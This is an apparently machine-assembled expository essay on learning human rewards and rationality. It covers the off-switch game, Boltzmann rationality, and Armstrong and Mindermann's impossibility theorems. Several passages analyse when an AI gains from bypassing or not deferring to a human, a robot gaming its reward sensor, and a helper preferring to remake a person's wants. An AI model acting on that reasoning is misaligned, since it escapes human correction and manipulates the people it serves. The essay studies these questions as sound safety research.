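# Learning human rationality and human reward together: why behaviour cannot separate them, and what that does to an AI's willingness to be switched off

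## The off-switch game and what it assumes about the human

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. It matters for AI safety because a system built to serve someone rarely has a complete statement of their wishes and, according to a well-known argument, a system unsure of those wishes has a reason to let the person switch it off. But people forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, so their behaviour reflects both what they want and how well they pursue it. An AI that learns from behaviour has to assume or infer something about both.

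### Rewards, policies and planners

In most AI research, a designer gives a system an objective, and the system finds actions that achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. The system looks for the policy, a way of choosing what to do in each situation, that has the highest expected reward. Writing a good reward function is the hard part. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward function is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

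Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, such as an expert's routes through a city, and searches for the reward function that best explains it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Some of that ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best. A more serious difficulty is that the classic form of the method assumes the person acts optimally or nearly so.

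Anyone who drops that assumption also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a planner, which is a procedure that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases. A planner and a reward function form a planner-reward pair, which is compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function. If someone has spent each month's pay by the twentieth, their behaviour is compatible with one pair in which they want to save but plan badly, and with another in which they want to spend and plan well.

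An assistance game models the AI and the person together. The AI's aim is to maximise the person's reward function, which only the person knows. It does not adopt the person's wants as its own, so a robot that learns that its owner likes coffee in the morning should fetch the owner coffee without wanting any itself. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's group introduced the modern version with an example about office supplies. The person first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

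Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.52 to a person and a staple is worth 0.48, and the AI starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the AI assumes that people act as if they were alone, it infers from the two paperclips that the person prefers paperclips, but not by how much. It then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, which the AI takes as a sign of near-indifference. So even when a person is fully competent, what their action reveals about their preferences depends on how they chose it, and in every assistance game the AI needs a model of how the person gets from wants to actions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which scaled the framework up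 to a Minecraft building task with over 10^400 possible goals, names this as one of two obstacles that had confined assistance games to toy problems.

### Three moves and an incentive

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) devised it in *The Off-Switch Game* to examine the worry that a machine with any fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, an AI is considering one action, which is worth some amount U to the person. The person knows U, which may be negative, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

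The AI moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead, for U, or presses the switch, for 0. Person and AI share the payoff. Write π(U) for the chance that the person lets an action of worth U go ahead, and E for an average over the AI's probabilities. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], and the incentive to defer is the difference between that and the AI's best alternative:

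Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The AI waits when Δ is positive. When Δ is negative, it acts if E[U] is above zero and switches itself off if E[U] is below zero.

In one example, an action's value, U, is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. A rational person lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch.

| The AI's move | Action is good (probability 0.7) | Action is bad (probability 0.3) | Expected value |
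|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting beats the best alternative by 3, so Δ = 3. All the gain over acting comes from the bad case, where the person presses the switch and avoids a loss of 10.

Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* generalises this. With a rational person Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI gives some probability to the action's being good and some to its being bad. The proof is short. A rational person lets through the actions with U ≥ 0 and no others, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. Set that against acting at once. The two payoffs agree when U is zero or more, and when U is negative waiting is better by −U, so the advantage of waiting over acting is the harm that the person prevents:

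E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)

Set it against switching off, and the advantage is the benefit that the person lets through:

E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0)

Neither quantity can be negative. Δ is the smaller of the two, because the AI compares waiting with the better alternative, so Δ cannot be negative either. If good and bad actions both have positive probability, both quantities and Δ are positive. In the example, the two quantities are 3 and 7, so Δ is 3.

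The theorem holds as long as the AI is not certain, but the incentive shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. If the action is still worth either 10 or −10, and is good with probability p, then Δ is 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is 5 at even odds and 0.1 when p is 0.99. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's that shows the same pattern. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel, and the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

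Half a point is a weak safeguard, because a small penalty for asking the human would cancel it. The game includes no such penalty. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results hold only if human feedback carries no penalty.

### The likeness to the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare their theorem to one that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by learning something for free before a decision. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a brief proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let g(k, j) be the value of act j if an experiment has result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. Someone who sees the result first can pick the best act for each k, and expects the sum over k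 of the largest g(k, j). Someone who does not see it must pick one act j for all results, and expects the largest sum over k of g(k, j) that any single act gives. The informed chooser's expected value cannot be lower, since they can still pick the same act for every result.

In the off-switch game, the person's answer serves as the experiment. The answer is either "go ahead" or "stop", and if the person is rational, it reveals the sign of U. In the running example, an AI that learned the sign and then chose for itself would expect 7, the same as it expects from waiting.

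The two situations differ once the person is less than rational. Good's chooser receives a signal and stays free to ignore it, whereas an AI that waits has handed over the choice. Suppose the person's answer is a coin toss that has nothing to do with U. An AI that only observes the toss will ignore it, act, and expect 4 as before, while an AI that defers to the toss expects 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of lightning to show that if shutdown happens at random, independently of U, waiting is never better than the best of the other two moves. Skyrms observes that Good's proof assumes a decision maker who will choose well after learning, and he imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the experiment and then picks the worst act. In the off-switch game, the assumption of choosing well has to hold for the person, because the AI that waits leaves the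 decision to them.

Good's theorem has other conditions that carry over to the off-switch game. One is that the experiment must leave the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film scene in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Similarly, Neth suggests that an AI's proposal may change the preferences it was meant to reveal. Neth's main objections, however, concern the AI. A system that gives extra weight to worst cases, or puts some probability on its own updating going wrong, can have good reason to refuse free information, and then nothing guarantees that it will defer.

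### Noisy rationality

Nobody is rational in the sense that Theorem 1 requires, and some people are very far from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible, they remark, for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. To model less extreme failings they use noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value divided by β. Here the options are worth U and 0, so the chance that the action goes ahead is exp(U/β) divided by the sum of exp(U/β) and exp(0). That simplifies to the logistic formula:

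π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β is the noise level. As β approaches 0, the person becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit, π(U) approaches one half whatever U is. When β is 5, the person lets through an action worth +10 about 88% of the time, one worth +1 about 55% of the time, and one worth −10 about 12% of the time. The model therefore assumes that people err most often when little is at stake, which is not true of someone who panics in emergencies.

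Many papers define β the opposite way. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), for instance, 0 means random choice and infinity means perfect choice, so readers need to invert its values before comparing them with those in the off-switch game.

The formula is used throughout this literature. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chat assistants, which learns a reward function from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Part of its appeal is mathematical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists among its properties the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The same paper warns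 that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of their limits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, so a learner that expects only random slips will go wrong when it watches someone repeat the same mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard approaches treat β as a fixed number.

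### Two inputs, one of them assumed

The AI's incentive to defer thus depends on two things, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as uncertainty about the person's preferences and the assumption that the person acts on those preferences effectively. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes much the same pair as the AI's confidence in its own decision and its confidence in the person's. An AI that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, because Δ is zero if the person is rational and negative if the AI expects the person ever to choose wrongly.

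Designers have some control over the first input, the AI's uncertainty about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI that receives a noisy report of U, and varied how uncertain it was after the report. More uncertainty gave the AI a stronger incentive to wait. But the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, and less as the designer added more uncertainty.

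The second input includes what the person knows as well as how rationally they choose. Garber and Subramani's group give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which version it has, and only the user knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one, while new code gains 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old. If the assistant always waits for approval, a perfectly rational user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user because the user doesn't know which code the assistant has.

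An AI's assumptions about how people choose can also determine whether a person can correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a building task with two possible target shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for someone who wants the first shape, and one of two equally good moves for someone who wants the second. The robot treats the person as an expert working alone. If it starts with probability 0.3 on the first shape and sees a block go to the side, its probability rises to at most 0.46, however rational it assumes the person is. This is still below one half, so it builds the second shape even if the person wants the first. Placing the block on top would only make the robot more confident in the second shape. A robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what they signal is not bound by this limit.

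In the original off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the AI a model of the human, π or β, at the outset. The AI has no doubt about this model, and they leave the effects of a wrong one to future work. A working system would have to get its model from somewhere, most obviously from the person's behaviour, which it is already using to learn the reward.

Suppose an AI has proposed many actions, each worth either +10 or −10, and has seen the person allow 70% of them. Perhaps 70% were good and the person judged every one correctly. Then Δ for the next proposal is 3, as before. But it may be that all of them were good and the person wrongly stopped 30%, as a noisily rational person with β at about 11.8 would. Then acting is worth 10, waiting is worth 7, and Δ is −3. The record of approvals is identical in both cases, but the AI does better by waiting in the first and by going around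 the person in the second.

Wängberg and colleagues show that a person with two options who sometimes picks the worse one is equivalent to a rational person whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed, which lets them apply ordinary game theory to irrational players. The equivalence is a problem for an AI that has to decide whether to obey, because the person's choices alone don't show whether they made a mistake or wanted something different. Similarly, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), β, the parameter that sets how noisy a person's choices are, is not identifiable unless the learner already has a known reward function to calibrate against. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, without further assumptions, a person's policy is compatible with any reward function. These results raise the question of what happens to an AI's incentive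 to defer when it must learn both what a person wants and how well the person chooses from the same behaviour.

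## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's biases from their wants

Watching a person for longer may not be enough for an AI to tell whether they are careless or careful. In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI's task is to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and judged it wide open.

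Models are usually judged by how accurately they predict, but Christiano argued that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Predictive accuracy doesn't help with this, because an accurate model predicts the mistakes too. (In one simulated experiment, a learner predicted behaviour well and still inferred a useless reward function.) Christiano granted that a crude model of error is good enough in narrow domains such as driving, but doubted that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

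Armstrong and Mindermann proved theorems that formalise this worry. They assume the AI knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the environment works, which is everything that observation could supply. Such an AI can already predict every action, so it would learn nothing from watching further.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their Theorem 1 shows that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. One such planner ignores its input and always returns that policy, which proves the claim. The theorem also shows that any planner that can produce the policy will produce it from some reward function. So behaviour rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce it.

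Suppose that every day a dieter chooses porridge over a pastry at breakfast, and cake over no cake after dinner. An AI helper that has access to this policy is about to order tomorrow's food, and it aims to maximise the dieter's reward function. The following five planner-reward pairs are all compatible with the dieter's choices.

| Planner | Reward function | What the helper orders |
|---|---|---|
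| Indifferent: returns this policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Anything, since all orders are worth the same |
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the dieter does, 0 for the alternative | Porridge and cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the dieter does, 0 for the alternative | Pastry and no cake |
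| Weak-willed: takes the best option at breakfast but always eats cake | 1 for porridge and 1 for going without cake, 0 otherwise | Porridge and no cake |
| Negated weak-willed: takes the worst option at breakfast and always eats cake | −1 for porridge and −1 for going without cake, 0 otherwise | Pastry and cake |

The helper has only four possible orders, and each is the best one under one of these pairs, though most people would pick the weak-willed planner.

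Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. Anyone can build them mechanically from a policy without knowing anything about the person. The dieter never makes a mistake under the greedy planner and always makes one under the anti-greedy planner. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn of an AI that mistakes people's irrationalities for their values and then optimises for them, as the helper does when it keeps supplying cake. The last pair comes from negating both the planner and the reward function in the weak-willed pair. For any planner p, the negated planner −p does with a reward function R whatever p would have done with −R, so −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R.

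Asking the dieter doesn't get around this. Saying "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is one more thing the dieter does, and a complete policy already includes it. A weak-willed dieter says it sincerely, while one who is greedy in the sense of the table says it because saying it is rewarding. To treat the remark as evidence about whether the dieter wants cake, the AI has to assume that people mostly tell the truth about their wants, and it can't learn that from the remark.

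Assigning probabilities to the pairs of planner and reward function does not help either. To work out how likely a reward function is, given a policy, the AI needs the probability of the policy under that reward function, which depends on the prior probability of each planner. Two compatible pairs both predict exactly the observed behaviour, so observing it does not change their relative odds. If the AI initially assigns the weak-willed pair three times the probability of its negation, it will still do so after observing the dieter for a lifetime.

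### How badly a helper can do

A cautious helper might look for an order that is tolerable whatever the dieter wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take a limit on this approach from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If the signal can be wrong in any way, the robot has no good reason to leave the shower and bake cakes, since the cake reading might be the faulty one.

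Their theorem concerns worst-case regret, the most reward that a policy could lose compared with the best policy. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each reward function with a mirror image. Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and the mirrored function gives 1 − r wherever the original gives r. A policy that earns g over t steps under the original therefore earns t − g under the mirror. If M and m are the most and the least that any policy could earn under the original, the policy's regret is M − g under the original and g − m under the mirror. These add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of M − m. The theorem follows from choosing the reward function for which M − m is greatest. The agent can't adapt its policy to the right function, because some corruption of each makes the two look identical.

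In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's policy takes the place of the faulty signal. It is a distorted copy of the policy that would be best for them, and an unrestricted planner can distort it in any way. Suppose that only the cake matters and that a wrong choice loses 1. If the helper orders cake with probability q, its expected loss is q if the dieter wants to abstain and 1 − q if the dieter wants cake. The lowest loss it can guarantee is one half, which it could achieve by tossing a coin without having watched the dieter.

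This bounds the worst case but doesn't establish how probable it is. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since a signal that can be wrong in any way has no connection to the truth.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a helper that can change the person, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Let the helper either leave a rational person alone or remake them into a perfect pursuer of some new reward function. Their behaviour after the change fits two accounts: they still want what they wanted before and are acting against it, or they now want the new thing and are getting it. Suppose the person can earn at most 0.1 a day under their original reward function, and the new function is so easy to satisfy that pursuing it would yield 1 a day while still yielding 0.095 under the original. A helper that gives the second account a probability of only 1%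 expects 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.095, or about 0.104, from remaking the person, so it prefers that to the 0.1 from leaving them alone. If the person was less than rational to begin with, the helper can gain even if it gives the second account no probability, by turning them into a perfect pursuer of their original reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, the grounds on which most people would object.

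### Why more environments don't help

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the older ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning into two kinds. One kind, which they call representational, covers harmless changes of units, such as doubling every reward, and of zero point, such as adding the same amount to every reward. A constant reward function is a special case because it makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out.

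The other kind of ambiguity is experimental. Someone who always walks home past the bakery may like the bakery or may just be taking the shortest way, and an observer can find out by closing the road. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose how actions lead from state to state can remove all ambiguity of this kind, leaving only the choice of units. The number of experiments needed is small and grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

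Behaviour in a single environment leaves more ambiguity. Even if the person is known to plan in a noisily rational way, their behaviour determines the reward only up to what researchers call shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Shaping adds a bonus for being in a state and subtracts the discounted bonus expected in the next one. Along any route, all the bonuses except the first cancel, so the person's choices stay the same.

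All of this assumes the planner is known. Amin and Singh's agent acts optimally in every environment the observer devises. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of ambiguity, which arises when the agent may be irrational. New environments may not reduce it. The observer can offer the dieter cake at breakfast, lock it in a cupboard or charge £10 a slice. Each experiment may rule out a particular planner, such as one that always eats cake. But whatever the dieter does becomes part of a longer policy, and the recipes for building the three degenerate pairs work on that policy too, as does negation. This ambiguity also matters more than the choice of units, because a helper that gets the units wrong still orders the right food.

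Choices can also fail to separate a person's biases from their surroundings. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the user always recognises a success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will then seem to succeed 70% of the time. The paper proves that this user and an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 70% of the time will produce the same distribution of choices over any length of time, provided that they start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, so no test based on choices alone can tell them apart better than guessing.

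They also show that an observer can detect a different bias by interfering. If a user discounts failures more heavily the surer they are of an option, the observer can make that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while the biased user carries on. The test works because the observer knows in advance that the user is one of these two types. It cannot detect a user who overlooks a fixed share of successes but sees every failure correctly, since that user sees forced failures just as anyone else would.

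Weak assumptions about the planner may not be enough to identify the reward function either. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the observer assumes only that the person's average regret falls to zero as they learn, and in general can infer no more than the person's preferred action in each state. Assuming noisy rationality instead restores guarantees about the whole reward function.

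### Does a preference for simplicity help?

The argument so far allows any planner, however contrived. Theorems of this type usually stop being an obstacle in practice once the learner favours simple hypotheses. Nobody can prove from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, but "it rises every day" is a simpler rule than "it rises every day until tomorrow", and learners that prefer simpler rules do well. An AI might similarly apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest pair of planner and reward compatible with the person's behaviour.

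Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

The argument uses six operations that a programmer could write in a few lines each:

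1. Attach the zero reward function to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. Apply a planner to its reward function to get a policy.
4. Put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.
5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward function that pays 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

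Short chains of these operations convert any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Operation 3 recovers the policy, operation 5 turns it into the indifferent planner, and operation 1 attaches the zero reward. Operations 3, 6 and 2 give the greedy pair, and adding operation 4 gives the anti-greedy pair. A programming language is c-reasonable if each of these three chains, and operation 4 alone, increases the complexity of a pair by at most c.

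The simplest pair compatible with the person's policy, whatever it is, can be converted into any of the three degenerate pairs by adding at most c to its complexity, which proves Proposition 7. If the simplest pair takes a program of a million bits and c is 100, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,100 bits. Proposition 8 follows from Operation 4, which negates a pair and adds at most c to its complexity. Applying the operation twice restores the original pair, so the complexities of a pair and its negation differ by at most c. Simplicity therefore does little to distinguish a sensible account of the dieter from one in which they want the opposite.

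How much a small difference in length matters depends on how the AI uses simplicity. A common rule halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit of program, so a pair only ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. The propositions also don't establish which of two rival pairs is shorter. To conclude that Occam's razor would mislead an AI, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

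Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that complexity depends on the choice of language, and that someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every rival takes pages. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have long disagreed about what makes a language reasonable. The requirement that c be small excludes the rigged language, because the conversions would be very complex in it. The definition still rests on an intuition about which values of c are small enough. But an engineer who chose the rigged language would have to know the sensible pair already and would be building it into the language.

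Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help. The indifferent planner ignores its input, so it runs about as fast as the policy does. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to run the policy once for every available action, but a version that can read the code of its reward function can detect that the code was built from a policy and run the policy directly. Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair fails too, because the zero reward function and the greedy planner are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could still use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest, dividing the complexity in any proportion.

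### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a sensible pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about what is rational, is not close to being the simplest. They offer three arguments, but acknowledge that their case is mostly qualitative, because formally defining "sensible" would come close to solving the whole problem.

One reason to expect a sensible pair to be complex is that human bias is intricate. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how large that effect is for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements of rationality vary, so the pair also has to specify whose judgements to use. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the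 same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment on a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one.

A critic can accept all three arguments and still reject the conjecture. Human behaviour is complex too, so the complexity of the sensible pair proves nothing unless it is compared with that of the simplest way of generating the behaviour. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces the dieter's behaviour represents their wants and their weaknesses, then combines the two. The sensible pair would then be the simplest pair, and every degenerate pair would contain that same program plus a few lines to disguise it. This could be true even though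 the sensible pair holds information about mistakes that the policy lacks. A program that computes planetary positions from the law of gravity holds information that a table of those positions lacks, yet it may be the shortest program that prints the table.

In a 2021 post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong restates the case in terms of that extra information. He argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy does. A sensible pair allows the AI to calculate how much reward the dieter lost through each choice in each situation. The degenerate pairs give a trivial result, such as no mistakes anywhere. The sensible pair could be as simple as the policy only if a short procedure could extract all these mistakes from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

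Failure to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists, because there is no general method for finding the shortest one. But for the critic to be right, the brain must also be built roughly as the formalism describes, with wants in one part and a planner in another. Christiano thought this unlikely because he saw human decisions as the product of a mess of interacting processes. He thought the best candidate for what the brain optimises was something like reproductive success, which is not what researchers are trying to learn. On balance, the conjecture is plausible but unproved.

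Proposition 8 holds even if the critic is right and the sensible pair is the simplest of all, because its negation is still at most c longer. An AI that uses simplicity to decide between helping the dieter and doing the reverse is therefore relying on the extra length of two minus signs.

### The comparison with physics

A broader objection is that the argument proves too much, since every science has rival theories that fit all the data. Armstrong addresses this in the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, using a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment can tell them apart and an engineer can use either. Two accounts of a person's wants can also agree completely about what the person will do, but they can lead to vastly different outcomes depending on which one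 an AI maximises.

A comment under the post gives two examples. An AI might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and drinks it only because they can't wake up otherwise. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that someone who has never tried heroin really wants it and is mistaken to abstain, since they would seek out more after the first dose. Most people accept the first inference and reject the second, for reasons that can't be found in the behaviour.

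The critic can reply that the problem of splitting one object into two parts is not peculiar to wants. Physicists also use their theories to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and for that they have to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions. A theory whose "law" was simply a list of everything that ever happens would give absurd answers, because changing the starting conditions would change nothing. But physicists can run the same laws from many different starting points and see what follows. To do the same with a person, an observer would have to give the same planner different reward functions and watch what each one led to. People do come to want different things, but an observer who sees only behaviour can't tell when that has happened.

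### Looking inside, and how people manage

Even an AI that could examine the mechanism behind a person's behaviour might be unable to tell what the person wants. Armstrong's 2017 post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which contains an early version of the simplicity argument, begins with a machine whose whole program is to press button 0 until an outsider presses button X, then press button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. Perhaps the machine wants to press button 0 and X overrides that want, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press button 1 and X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps it is always rational and X changes which button it enjoys pressing. Knowing the entire program gives no basis for choosing between these interpretations.

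A program with meaningful labels would be more useful. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Her decision could come from a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. It could also come from one that estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. We would infer from the first program that Alice wants money, and from the second that she wants to lose. But this inference holds only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the neurons in Alice's brain have no such labels.

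In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that simplicity won't settle the labels either. The simplest way to divide a mind into "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" is to reduce the first two to bare wires and call everything else the action selector, which leaves no boundaries to describe. This is almost the indifferent planner again. A commenter objects that good programs are modular because modules make them shorter, and that if people find the notion of a preference useful for prediction, an AI probably will too. Armstrong replies that a division that comes easily to people, who share a theory of mind, need not come easily to a system without one. He allows that it might, and thinks the question is worth testing.

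People do read one another's wants, and often agree. Most would call the dieter weak-willed without hesitation. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who reach the same verdict from the same behaviour must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing it. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, compares reading people's wants to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong's version drops the requirement of rationality. The stance feels effortless, but so does recognising a face, which was very hard to program. The shared assumptions may still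 be wrong, and the disagreements between cultures that support Conjecture 9 suggest that people do not share all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Here behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The fit is inexact because what the dieter wants might be a fact about the dieter's mind rather than a moral claim. But calling it a mistake to eat the cake means judging the dieter by a standard that the behaviour doesn't contain. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a related conclusion about artificial agents, arguing that neither behaviour nor internal states provide an objective measure of how far a system pursues goals.

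Armstrong and Mindermann do not think this makes the task hopeless. Noisy rationality is too strong an assumption and simplicity is too weak, but they hope that an AI could start from a small set of normative assumptions somewhere in between and work out the rest, given enough data.

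## What extra assumptions settle, and what a wrong one costs

Most engineers who build reward-learning systems fix the planner in advance, and some let the system learn it under restrictions. Both approaches rely on assumptions that rule out some of the planner-reward pairs that fit a person's behaviour, but a false assumption may also rule out the true pair.

### Fixing the planner

Most of this work uses one of three planners. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise the ambiguity that remains under each. Fixing the planner removes the unlimited ambiguity of the impossibility theorem. For example, an observer who assumes that the dieter never makes mistakes has to conclude that the dieter wants cake. But several reward functions can still lead the same planner to the same policy, so the reward function is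 only partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a group.

Assuming that the human is an optimal planner leaves the largest group of rewards that fit the behaviour. An optimal planner's behaviour reveals which actions are best in each state, but not by how much or how the rest compare. Suppose one person values soup at 2, salad at 1 and a sandwich at 0, while another values soup at 2, salad at 0 and a sandwich at 1. Both order soup every day. A helper that has watched either of them knows to order soup, but has to guess between salad and a sandwich when the soup runs out. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of gap exists in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions.

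A noisily rational person reveals more, because their mistakes also carry information. If β is 1, the first eater orders soup about 67% of the time, salad 24% and a sandwich 9%. The difference in worth between any two lunches is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. An observer who knows β can therefore rank every policy, including those the person seldom follows.

Apart from shaping, whose bonuses cancel along any route, one other change to the reward function leaves a noisily rational person's behaviour the same. Skalse and Abate call it S′-redistribution, and it moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. For example, a walker might see a heron on half of their walks by the river and behave as if each walk were worth 1. A walk with a heron might be worth 2 and a walk without one 0, or the other way round. If the walker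 is frightened of herons, a walk with one might be worth −8 and a walk without one 10. All three pairs of values average 1, so the walker behaves identically in each case.

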